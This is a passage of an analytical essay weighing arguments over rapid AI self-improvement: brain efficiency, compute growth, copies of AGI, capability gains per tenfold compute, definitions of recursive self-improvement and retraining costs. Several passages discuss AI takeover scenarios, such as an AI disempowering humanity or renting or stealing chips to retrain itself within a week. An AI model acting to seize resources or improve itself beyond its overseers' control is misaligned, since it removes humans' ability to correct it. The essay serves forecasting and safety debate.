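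Cannell replied that these savings require reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and may never be practical at room temperature. He conceded that he should have said the brain is near the limit for *conventional* computation. This concession is important because inventors can sometimes get around the limits of existing engineering, but not the limits of thermodynamics.

Yudkowsky joined the debate with a simpler objection. A neuron releases around 10,000 molecules to carry one spike across a synapse, and then has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane. He didn't see how that could be within a factor of 1,000 of the best possible efficiency. Cannell answered that an analogue device needs many particles to make its signal stand out from the noise, but Yudkowsky was not persuaded that this explained the need for 10,000 molecules.

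Physicists have given each side some support. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel says the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near the Landauer limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert says we should presume that evolution has highly optimised the brain because it uses so much energy. He adds that statistical physicists regard reversible computing as a non-starter. These views are compatible because the brain may be about as good as cells can make it and still be far from the physical limit.

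In April 2023, a reader who admired Cannell's analysis but could not judge the physics announced a contest in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and two others each won $150 that July, and Cannell contributed some of the money. The organiser rewarded new technical arguments rather than correct conclusions, so the prizes don't show who was right. But the organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, became much more sceptical of them.

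The most damaging arguments were about wires. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that copy a bit from one to the next, using energy each time. Byrnes gives the example of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long. If the voltage at one end rises smoothly over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. No tile holds an old bit for its neighbour to overwrite, so Landauer's minimum energy doesn't apply at each step.

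Ege Erdil, another of the winners, suggested testing the tile model on a real cable, and a fellow contestant worked out the numbers for 100 metres of coaxial cable. With a signal of one watt, 0.906 watts turn into heat, and the cable can carry at most about 1.6 × 10^11 bits per second. The loss is

0.906 / (1.6 × 10^11 × 100,000 mm) ≈ 6 × 10^−17 joules per bit per millimetre.

Cannell's supposed minimum was nearly 200 times higher. Wires inside chips do use as much energy as he said, but this is because of engineering constraints, not a theoretical minimum. The organiser concluded that the tile model was probably invalid, but found much of Cannell's discussion of design trade-offs sensible.

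A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* argued that Carlsmith's estimates can't be used to compare how efficiently brains and chips compute, because they give the computation a machine would need to model the brain's mechanisms, not the computation the brain itself performs.

The answer matters little. Byrnes pointed out that if an AGI used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less than the minimum wage. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 20 kilowatts cost $2 an hour. He expected the world to run out of GPUs long before it ran out of power for them. Cannell largely agreed, and wrote elsewhere that energy is a tight constraint for superintelligence but not for early AGI. By his arithmetic, the world's power supply could run 250 million AGIs at 20 kilowatts each. Energy therefore hardly limits an AI that has to beat the best individual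 or a large organisation, though it does limit one that has to outperform all of humanity combined.

### Room for better algorithms

Cannell admits that his case about software is "softer and less quantitative" than his case about hardware. Besides the argument that evolution and engineers arrived at the same design, he offers an analogy with video games. Every few years, new hardware made better games possible, and programmers soon discovered what it could do. But no programmer, however clever, will run Unreal Engine 5, a modern graphics system, on a 1970s Atari console. If AI researchers exhaust the possibilities of their hardware as quickly as game programmers did, an AGI will find little that they missed.

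The analogy is weaker than it looks, because game programmers know what they are trying to draw, while nobody knows what the most efficient program for general intelligence would be. Kokotajlo objected that Cannell measures the wrong things. Aeroplanes may still use more energy than birds per kilogram carried, but they are much more useful. Someone in 1900 could have shown that carrier pigeons were close to optimal and wrongly concluded that no machine would outcompete them. Kokotajlo thought that the efficiency that matters is how much an AI can achieve with the money and compute it starts with, and that Cannell had not shown this was near any limit.

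Yudkowsky expected better software partly because a chip can perform a billion steps per second, one after another, while a neuron can take part in only about 100. He thought a skilled designer could use long chains of steps to build general intelligence with fewer total operations. Cannell replied that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it takes one step at a time. In one clock cycle, it can either advance an ordinary program by one step or perform tens of thousands of simple calculations in parallel. The AI systems that have come closest to human ability all run many calculations in parallel, which supports Cannell, although it may partly reflect the chips that were available.

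Differences between people are better evidence about software, since human brains all perform roughly the same amount of computation. Cannell had argued that fame exaggerates how much Einstein's ability exceeded that of other scientists. The commenter who disagreed was 90 percent confident that 1,000 Einsteins would contribute more to theoretical physics than 10,000 average scientists, and 60 percent confident for chemistry. Cannell roughly accepted both figures, so he seems to grant that in some fields one brain can contribute more than ten others of about the same size, though he credits part of this to an early start and years of concentrated work.

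He still thinks human ability levels off near the top. In his view, harmful mutations hold most people back, so the most intelligent people are roughly at the brain's limit. Another commenter replied that, according to modern genetic studies, most variation in intelligence, as in height, seems to come instead from many common gene variants that each have a small effect. If so, nobody has ever had more than a fraction of the helpful variants, and we may learn little about the maximum even from von Neumann.

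The comparison with chimpanzees raises a similar difficulty. Cannell thinks humans gained language after a tenfold increase in training compute: threefold from a larger brain, threefold from a longer childhood, and a little from changes to the brain's design. A commenter asked whether animal brains are efficient too. If they are, humans overtook chimpanzees even though chimpanzees have efficient brains, so having an efficient brain wouldn't prevent humans from being overtaken too. If they aren't, Cannell has to explain what made the human brain different. He replied that the step to language can happen only once, but that doesn't establish whether animal brains are efficient.

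Measured progress since 2023 fits part of Cannell's view. Even at the higher of Epoch AI's two rates, algorithms have gained less than three orders of magnitude in efficiency since GPT-4. The gain was gradual and within the few orders of magnitude he allowed for. However, he expected AGI to use up most of the available improvement, and there is no clear sign yet that progress is slowing.

### Building a larger machine

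Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Cannell posted *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, argued in a comment that even if Cannell was right about the brain, a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory". Evolution had to fit the human brain into a skull, but a data centre has no similar size limit. Human brains use only a small part of the energy that people produce, and Habryka thought one power plant would be enough to run an AI that could easily disempower humanity.

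Cannell found the factory unimpressive, since the computers that train leading models already fill large buildings. A typical power plant produces one gigawatt, which he reckoned could supply about a million GPUs. He estimated that a data centre with that many GPUs would cost over $100 billion, and that Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 top-end GPUs a year. At ten GPUs for each human-level mind, the data centre could run 100,000 minds, and he doubted that even 100,000 copies of the next GPT model could easily disempower humanity. He agreed with Habryka about the longer run to a surprising extent. Hardware as efficient as the brain would let the same power plant run 100 million minds.

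By this point the dispute had moved from physics to algorithms and GPU production. A critic told Cannell that these were the real bottlenecks, that neither depends much on energy, and that he was really claiming a smarter-than-human AI could not improve either one quickly. Cannell replied to others that growing production by even one order of magnitude takes time. That is a good argument against a leap within days, but a much weaker argument that superintelligence is far away, because companies are building the hardware without waiting for an AI to do it. By the start of 2025, OpenAI alone had about half as many GPUs as Cannell's hypothetical data centre.

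Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year investment in AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, which is also the factor between one human brain and Cannell's superintelligence. A developer that could already run 100,000 human-level minds would need another factor of 100,000, which would take five years.

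They don't assume the trend will last, because investors may stop paying for it, and power, chips and raw materials may run short. Chips also spend more time exchanging data as systems grow, so a machine ten times as large does less than ten times the useful work. Cannell made the same point about supercomputers in 2023. But these obstacles affect how soon developers can afford a superintelligence that matches all of humanity, and they apply to running it as much as to training it.

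### Copies and speed

Training a model takes far more computation than using it once, so a developer that has just finished a training run has enough chips to run many copies. Suppose an AGI had the same size and training data as Llama 3.1-405B and trained for 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months. Its training would take 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cluster would average 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

To run the finished model, the chips perform about two FLOP for each of its 405 billion weights for every token. Cannell puts the speed of human thought at about ten tokens per second. One copy at that speed takes

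2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10 ≈ 8 × 10^12 FLOP per second,

and the cluster can run

(3.8 × 10^18) / (8 × 10^12) ≈ 470,000 copies.

The developer could also run 47,000 copies at ten times human speed. In one year they would do as much thinking as 47,000 people do in ten. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, a superintelligence has to beat a group of experts of about that size. If each copy were as good as an expert, and the copies worked together as well as people do, the hardware that trained one AGI might be enough to meet that standard without further training.

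This result depends heavily on how the AGI learns. A network the size of a brain that needed only one lifetime of experience would take 10^25 FLOP to train (10^16 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds). A cluster that finished this training in 10^7 seconds would need to run at 10^18 FLOP per second, which is enough to run only 100 copies afterwards. Language models allow many more copies because they are small compared with a brain and learn from thousands of lifetimes of text. Cannell expects AGI to resemble a brain, and the closer the resemblance, the fewer copies its developer can run on the same chips.

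Cannell has other reasons to expect fewer copies. During training, a GPU can process many stretches of existing text at once, but a model generating text or reasoning has to produce its tokens one after another, which uses the chip much less efficiently. If every copy also kept learning separately while it worked, as his view of AGI suggests, each token would take about three times as much computation, and the copies could no longer share one set of weights. So 470,000 is close to an upper limit for that cluster.

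His main reply was that running more copies of a mind, or running it faster, doesn't make it a larger mind. A developer can use extra compute to make an AGI think faster or to run more of them in parallel, but he said the total human-equivalent power stays the same either way. He thought that AI at roughly human level but 100 or 1,000 times human speed might arrive soon, and said this was not the kind of foom Yudkowsky had predicted. He also expected digital minds to be much less varied than people, because training is so expensive that there would be many copies of only a few.

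Genewein and colleagues accept that running more copies of a model does not make the model itself more intelligent, but they doubt that this matters much. They write that if millions or billions of human-level systems each ran orders of magnitude faster than a person, it would be hard to argue that this was not the step to superintelligence. Existing models can already achieve a lot when used heavily. In large runs, AI systems have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In another effort, they translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks.

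Copies of an AI also have advantages that human organisations lack. One copy can pass on almost everything it has learned to the others, whereas people have to compress what they know into speech or writing. An AI chief executive could talk with every employee directly, so a company would need fewer layers of management. Developers could train one copy as a specialist and then duplicate it as often as they needed.

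Much of a human organisation's strength, however, comes from differences among its people. Identical copies of a model are well suited to work that splits into independent parts, but Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question whether such copies can also gain from working together as different specialists do. Some problems also cannot be solved by brute force. In chess, as in nearly every realistic domain, progress came from cleverer search, and faster computers alone would not have been enough.

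A more basic limit may be that models learn concepts people have already formed. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but only on science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model would reason its way to general relativity without the idea of universal gravitation or the tools of calculus. If AI can't form such ideas itself, a single model might stay near human level however much training compute it gets. A large collective of models might still go further, in which case extra compute would be better used to run models than to train bigger ones, the reverse of what Cannell's claim implies.

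### Capability per tenfold compute

Many copies of an ordinary physicist might never do what Einstein did, so an AI that has to beat the best individual at everything may need to be a better model as well as a faster one. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in a June 2025 comment on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* that once AI matches top humans, each tenfold increase in compute would make it about 1.2 standard deviations better.

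A standard deviation measures how widely people in a profession differ. In a field of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the middle ranks about 300,000th, someone four above ranks about 60th, and the best person is roughly five above. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* explains where the 1.2 figure comes from. Greenblatt mainly has in mind effective compute gained through better algorithms, which also make a model cheaper to run. Each tenfold gain therefore lets a developer run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, on top of the higher ability. A developer who trained a larger network instead would not get the extra copies or speed, because a larger network costs more to run.

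He compared several cases in which both ability and compute are roughly known:

| Comparison | Standard deviations per tenfold compute |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | about 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero while learning Go | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 6 |

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a US college admissions test, but by 1.9 on a calculus exam. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best.

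The figure for brains is extrapolated from differences between people. People whose brains are about 12 percent larger by volume, which is one standard deviation, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. It takes about 20 successive increases of 12 percent to make a brain ten times as large, which gives 20 × 0.3 = 6 standard deviations. Greenblatt gives this little weight because the people with larger brains may also be younger or have fewer harmful mutations, which would raise their scores regardless of brain size. He relies mostly on the record of language models, but the higher figures raise his estimate slightly above 1.

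These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much more compute the lowest standard of superintelligence would take. Greenblatt describes a Go program three standard deviations above the best human as strongly superhuman. For an AI that starts level with the best people, gaining three standard deviations at 1.2 per tenfold increase in effective compute takes 3 / 1.2 = 2.5 factors of ten, or about 300 times the compute. Cannell could reasonably call that "far more". It would take two and a half years at the tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate. If each tenfold increase added four standard deviations, as in the fastest part of AlphaGo Zero's training, about six times the compute would be enough, which is hardly "far more".

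Greenblatt also considers a much larger increase, which he thinks could happen within a year of AI taking over AI research. He starts with 20,000 AI copies that are nearly as good as the best human researchers and work at 50 times human speed, partly because they think faster and partly because they never rest and coordinate better. A millionfold gain in effective compute, from better software and no new chips, would turn them into 20 million copies working at 200 times human speed. They would do the work of four billion people, and each would be about six standard deviations above the best human. That would come close to Cannell's standard of an AI that outweighs humanity, but it would require the software improvement that Cannell considers very unlikely.

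The estimate is speculative, as Greenblatt says, with "huge error bars" on the 1.2. Nobody has observed people six standard deviations better than the best, so nobody knows how much they would achieve. In some fields, the returns may shrink soon after AI passes the best human.

Cannell had a different reason for expecting progress beyond human level to require a lot of compute. He thought GPT-4 was already broader than it needed to be, and that most further value would come from deeper skill in particular fields. If it took a trillion parameters just to become the world's best programmer in one language, an AI that beat the best person in every field would have to be enormous. This is the best argument for his claim at the lowest standard. But he offered the trillion only as an illustration, and OpenAI's reasoning models have since become much better at mathematics and programming with almost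 no improvement in pretraining, which suggests that much extra skill doesn't require a larger network.

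## What recursive self-improvement means for a neural network

If greater skill doesn't always require a larger network, an AI might become more skilled by improving itself. Cannell claims that neural networks mostly do this automatically, to the extent that they do it at all. This claim is hard to judge because people use "recursive self-improvement" for several different processes. The oldest meaning of the term doesn't involve a program editing its own code.

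### From ultraintelligent machines to seed AI

The mathematician I. J. Good described recursive self-improvement before it had that name, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

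Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain an artificial neural network that would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, with people teaching it much as they teach a child. Ultraintelligent machines would then design their successors, on principles Good didn't try to guess, and the intelligence explosion would come from this design work rather than from the first machine's learning. Good also thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. That is a much smaller increase than Cannell's "far more", though Good gave no calculation for it.

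Yudkowsky (1999) described the process as happening within a single program. In *Re: seed AI*, a message to a mailing list, he wrote that he had invented the term "seed AI", and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Source code is the text programmers write to create a program. According to *Seed AI*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by prhodes, Swimmer963 and colleagues, the program might start with very little intelligence and reach human level or beyond through many rewrites. Yudkowsky thought an AI could become unusually good at this work. He compared human programmers to blind painters who place one dot at a time, and suggested giving the AI a sense for code that works as sight does for pictures.

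In his 2008 essays he gave the example of programmers asking an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory. It can install the new one and start the next task with a better memory. People have never done the equivalent. Farming supported more inventors and science gave them better methods, but neither changed the circuitry of their brains.

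Yudkowsky compared the difference to two ways of holding a bond. If an investor spends the interest each year, the total received grows in a straight line, y = m × t. If the investor buys more bonds with it, growth depends on what has already accumulated:

dy/dt = m × y, which gives y = e^(m × t).

He used equations like these to show that a process that feeds back into itself should behave differently from one that doesn't. He didn't think they could predict what an AI would do.

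Feedback can also die out. An optimising compiler is a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Yudkowsky supposed that one applied to itself might gain 50 percent in speed. But the faster version has the same list of tricks, so a second pass finds nothing new. Whether a process dies out depends on how much further improvement each gain makes possible. If each gain leads to another k times as large, and k is below 1, then

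total gain = first gain × 1 / (1 − k).

At k = 0.5, a first gain of 10 percent leads to a total gain of 20 percent. At k = 0.9, it leads to a total gain of 100 percent. When k is above 1, each gain is larger than the one before, and growth continues until k falls or a needed resource runs out.

Yudkowsky borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the number of new fissions that each fission causes. He thought an AI was very unlikely to stay in the narrow range of k that produces steady, moderate progress. One reader objected that people who keep studying the same subject learn less and less from the same effort. Hanson compared minds to cities, which improve through thousands of small adjustments because no grand theory of cities exists. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had shown no diminishing returns on the way to the human brain. That is some evidence about progress up to human level,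 but little about progress beyond it, where k could fall as an AI uses up the best ideas.

### When a gain counts as recursive

Under the strict definition, an improvement is recursive only if it makes the system better at producing the next one. The practical test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces its next improvement.

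The compiler fails this test, because its one improvement makes it faster without helping it find another. Much ordinary learning fails too. A chess program that trains against itself gets better at chess, but the rule that adjusts its weights stays the same, and skill at chess doesn't help it learn. Language models are a harder case, because some of what they learn may help them learn more.

Technical progress is harder to exclude. Engineers use computers to design faster computers, and several of Yudkowsky's readers argued in 2008 that the computer industry was already improving itself. They had a point under the strict definition, provided the whole industry counts as the "self". In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to, and the answer can change whether a process counts as self-improvement. When a language model writes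 training code for its successor, the first model's weights don't change, so the company that owns both models has improved but the first model has not.

Good's idea allows this wider reading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it as a technological feedback process that could involve many AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers. The paper reserves the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for cases in which AI systems do much of the work of proposing, testing and installing successive improvements, with limited human direction. It also warns that greater use of AI is not enough to show that such a process exists. A company could have AI write nearly all its code and still take as long to develop each new model as the last.

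Researchers have published few clear examples of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external measure. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the measure or the process by which it improves. This distinction differs slightly from the strict definition of RSI, since a system could become better at improving itself while people keep the measure fixed. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, uses the strict definition and also finds that few systems meet it, though one of its diagrams labels the ordinary, non-recursive loop "RSI". Chen and colleagues caution that outsiders see only what leading AI companies publish, so the most advanced examples may be missing.

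### What there is to improve

A seed AI has one thing to edit, its source code. An AI system built on a neural network has several, and they differ greatly in what a change costs:

| What changes | Example | Cost of one round | When the gain is recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training a model further on its own correct solutions | From a tiny fraction of a training run to a whole one | The new weights make the model better at producing its next improvement |
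| Learning algorithm and architecture | A better rule for adjusting weights | Usually a full run, plus tests | A model trained with the new rule finds a better rule |
| Training data | A model writes exercises for its successor | Generating the data, then training on it | The successor writes better exercises |
| Tools and prompts | An agent rewrites the software that runs it | Little or no training | The rewritten agent is better at rewriting |
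| Research process | An AI chooses and runs experiments | Whatever the experiments cost | The results speed up later research |

Tools and prompts most resemble Yudkowsky's editable source code. Chen and colleagues use "harness" to mean everything around a model that lets it act as an agent: its instructions, tools, stored memories and the code that connects them. Both people and the model can read and edit the harness, and their edits can accumulate indefinitely, whereas a revised answer is lost when the task ends.

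The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that rewrites its own code. It tests each change, keeps an archive of varied agents, and lets the modified agents take part in the next round. This satisfies the test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*. However, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that the system still depends on benchmarks and criteria that people designed.

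Every self-improvement loop needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, and degrades where no program can. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse. In one well-known method, a model criticises and revises its own output, and the gains level off after a few rounds. A model that relies only on its own feedback is therefore in much the same position as the compiler.

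### Weights and source code

In 2023, a contributor to the forum LessWrong argued that seed AI makes little sense for neural networks. Training finds a network's weights by a kind of search, rather than a programmer writing them, and the result has no clearly separated parts with known functions. The contributor knew of nobody who could write an accurate program for recognising handwritten digits by hand, although even small networks do this well. A model that examined its own weights would find billions of numbers, not a badly written procedure that it could fix.

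The contributor accepted that a far more capable AI might take apart and redesign its own mind, but expected AI to become dangerous well before then. Until AI could do that, the feedback would come from models helping to train better successors, with each round costing a lot of money.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about human brains in 2008. He argued that they could not easily join a cascade of self-improvement, even if copied into computers, because they are tangled, undocumented, and not designed to be upgraded. He was contrasting brains with AI, but the description fits a trained neural network about as well.

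One of several readers who replied compared the weights to compiled code, the machine-readable version of a program that programmers rarely edit. On this view, the source code is the much shorter program that defines and trains the network, and an AI can edit it like any other software. The reader doubted that such edits would gain much, but large gains have proved possible. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given result has fallen at least threefold a year. People, rather than AI, found most of those gains.

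Another reader thought an AI might learn to predict the effect of changing particular weights, as AI systems have learned to predict how proteins fold, and could then build new abilities into a network directly. The contributor replied that working out how each weight should change requires running the network on examples and measuring its errors, or something equivalent, which training already does. A third participant added that even if direct editing were possible, further training would probably be a more efficient way to get the same behaviour.

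An AI could avoid the problem by building tools that extend its abilities without changing its network. One reader suggested calling this "recursive self-empowerment", and it is recursive if the tools help to build better tools. People have extended themselves in the same way. They are very bad at solving large logic puzzles in their heads, such as finding true-or-false values for hundreds of statements that satisfy a long list of conditions, so they invented computers and wrote programs that solve many such puzzles quickly. A puzzle solver is useful only for problems that someone can turn into the right kind of puzzle, so the gain may be large but limited to those problems.

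Zhang and colleagues make the weights argument more formal. They argue that complete self-improvement may require introspection, the ability of a system to simulate and evaluate its own operation. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can access a full description of itself, and Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to construct theoretical self-improving programs. They find no evidence that current language models have this kind of access to their own weights. They also prove that no procedure can decide in every case whether a change is an improvement.

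Unreadable weights are an obstacle for a model that edits itself in place, but much less of one for a model that designs a successor. The engineers who built GPT-4 could not read its weights either, but they went on to build better models by working with training code, experiments and chips. An AI that took over their job could do the same. The argument therefore counts against Yudkowsky's seed AI but does not refute Good's version of recursive self-improvement.

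### What a retraining cycle costs

A seed AI could start using a new algorithm as soon as it restarted, but a new neural network design usually has to be trained before it brings any benefit. A better learning algorithm doesn't improve the weights that the old one already produced, and a new architecture may be incompatible with those weights. A full round of self-improvement therefore usually requires a training run.

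Cannell turned this into a speed limit in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. With his estimate of a million high-end GPUs in the world, the daily total is

10^6 GPUs × 10^15 FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP per day.

A week comes to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If human level takes C and each further level takes ten times as much as the last, training n further levels one after another takes

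10C + 100C + … + 10^n × C = C × (10^(n+1) − 10) / 9.

With C = 10^24, two levels take 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and about 31 hours. A third brings the total to 1.11 × 10^27 FLOP and nearly 13 days. With C = 10^26, the first level alone takes 11.6 days. A week is therefore enough time for two levels at the low end of Cannell's range, but not for even one at the high end.

Cannell's own answers, about three steps from the lower starting point and not quite one from the higher, make sense if the AI spends the whole week on a single run. The week's total compute is 600 times the lower starting point of 10^24, or 2.8 factors of ten, and six times the higher one of 10^26, or 0.8 of a factor. But a single run includes only one redesign, so the improvement isn't recursive. Cannell also noted that successive GPT models seemed to differ by a factor of 100 rather than ten. With steps of that size, the AI could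 complete one step in a week from the lower starting point, but would need almost four months for the first step from the higher one.

The calculation is based on every chip running at full speed all the time. In practice, chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so 40 percent of top speed is more realistic. That lowers the week's total to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and two steps from 10^24 take a little over three days.

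Getting the chips would be harder. Cannell estimated that about a tenth of them were available to rent at any time, and that renting every top-model GPU would cost more than $1 million an hour. Chips scattered around the world also exchange data slowly, which he thought could reduce the useful compute by a factor of 10 to 100. With a tenth of the GPUs running at 40 percent of full speed, the first step from 10^24 would take about three days and the second another month. His limit therefore overestimated what an AI could have done in 2023.

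Data centres have grown since. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month. At 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP per run, that is 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP a month, or 1.1 × 10^26 a week. Lee expected another site, Colossus 2, to have more than twice Fairwater Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

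| Hardware | FLOP in a week | Tenfold steps from 10^24 | Tenfold steps from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's high-end GPUs, 2023, full speed | 6 × 10^26 | 2 | 0 |
| The same GPUs at 40 percent | 2.4 × 10^26 | 2 | 0 |
| A tenth of them at 40 percent | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, December 2025 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2, barely | 0 |
| Colossus 2, end of 2026 (forecast) | over 2.2 × 10^26 | 2 | 0 |
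| Fairwater Wisconsin, end of 2027 (forecast) | about 1.1 × 10^27 | 2, almost 3 | 1 |

Lee's site figures assume 16-bit arithmetic, and training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double them. Even without that, one site may soon do more in a week than Cannell thought the whole world could do in 2023. An AI whose developer already runs it at such a site would not need to rent or steal chips over the internet, and slow connections between continents would not matter.

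Training runs have grown too. If training the first AGI takes as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, a run ten times larger would use 9.4 × 10^27 FLOP. That run would take about two months at Fairwater Wisconsin and up to ten months at Colossus 2.

Cannell's argument holds up better if it doesn't depend on the number of chips. Suppose a developer trains the first AGI by using all its chips for three months. A run ten times as large would occupy the same chips for 30 months, whether the developer has ten thousand or ten million. This limit weakens only if the first AGI's training run is small relative to its developer's total computing capacity. That is quite possible, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP each, and the Atlanta site could complete a 10^26 FLOP run about every six days.

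### Rounds that need no larger run

Cannell presents the calculation as a limit on what an AI could gain from hardware without better software. It assumes that each level needs ten times as much compute as the last, so the AI's new designs save no compute. But better designs are largely meant to save compute. If each design outperforms the last with the same compute, Cannell's million GPUs could complete six rounds a week at 10^26 FLOP each, or 600 at 10^24.

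Small gains would then add up quickly. Six rounds that each made training 20 percent more efficient would triple its efficiency, which is about what Epoch AI estimates for a year of progress in pretraining. The AI would have to find each of those improvements in about a day. Cannell doubts that many remain, but that doubt is part of his argument about software, which the retraining limit does not strengthen.

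Many rounds of self-improvement might not need a full training run either. In the comments under *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, the reader who imagined a company whose AI researchers were themselves AIs expected large training runs to be infrequent. These researchers would mostly fine-tune existing models (train them a little further on a small amount of new data), or combine several models and fine-tune the result. Better methods would also let models learn more from each example.

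Fine-tuning can be very cheap. To train a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B on another billion tokens takes

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP,

or about one part in 16,000 of its original training. A thousand of Cannell's GPUs at 40 percent of full speed would finish in under two hours.

Cannell replied that as long as GPUs were so much less efficient at generating text than at training on it, models could gain lasting new knowledge only through large training runs. He added that even the brain, which learns continuously, relies on short, frequent bursts of training, for instance by replaying memories during sleep. The commenter answered that fine-tuning is already a short training run and that the model permanently retains what it learns from it.

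Later models support the commenter's view to a fair extent. OpenAI's o1 and o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, so a developer can make large gains without repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage. But their post-training was more than light fine-tuning, because a model has to produce many long attempts at each problem before the algorithm can reward the good ones. Cannell said GPUs do this kind of work inefficiently.

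Another commenter forecast a slower explosion, in which the first few generations would each take a few months and bring less than a twofold improvement. Software alone would eventually provide a factor of 10 to 1,000 before further progress required new hardware, and a hundredfold gain might take 6 to 12 months. If no generation doubles performance, a hundredfold gain takes at least seven generations, which leaves an average of less than two months for each even over a full year. The forecast therefore requires later generations to arrive faster than the first few. This progress would be much faster than the sixfold a year that Epoch AI measures, but far slower than a leap within days.

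Cannell's limit also leaves out the cost of designs that fail. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion, one participant described a scheme in which a model proposes new AI designs, a program trains and scores them, and the model uses the scores to propose better ones. Each candidate would cost at least $2 million to train, and the participant guessed that the search would take several thousand runs. At 3,000 runs, finding a good design would cost at least $6 billion. The participant gave this as one reason why foom could not happen without much more compute.

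Smaller tests would use less compute. If an AI tried 20 designs at a hundredth of full scale for each one it adopted, the tests would add only a fifth to the compute for a round. But some improvements can be detected only in large runs, and if all 20 tests had to be full-sized, the round would take 21 times as much compute as the single run that Cannell counts.

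## Whether ordinary training already improves itself

Redesigning a network and retraining it takes a lot of time and compute. Cannell thinks that neural networks mostly improve themselves by learning, without any redesign. He gave this idea one sentence in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, but had used the same language in his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. That essay describes the brain as a general learner that starts with a learning algorithm, a system of rewards and a rough initial layout, and learns almost everything else. He writes that the defining feature of such a machine is "continuous recursive self-improvement", because it optimises both the outside world and its own optimisation process. Yet the essay also uses "self-improvement" for ordinary learning, in which the machine updates its internal programs after each new observation.

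His 2023 remark could therefore mean at least four things:

- Training changes a network's weights, so the network gets better.
- Training teaches the network how to learn new tasks.
- The network produces data for its own further training.
- The network controls the rule that changes its weights.

All four processes exist, but they differ in how much of the work people have to do and in how far each gain helps produce the next, which is the strict test of recursion.

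### Better weights from a fixed rule

A successful training run improves a network by changing its weights. But the rule for changing them is a short formula that engineers choose before the run starts, and it stays the same throughout.

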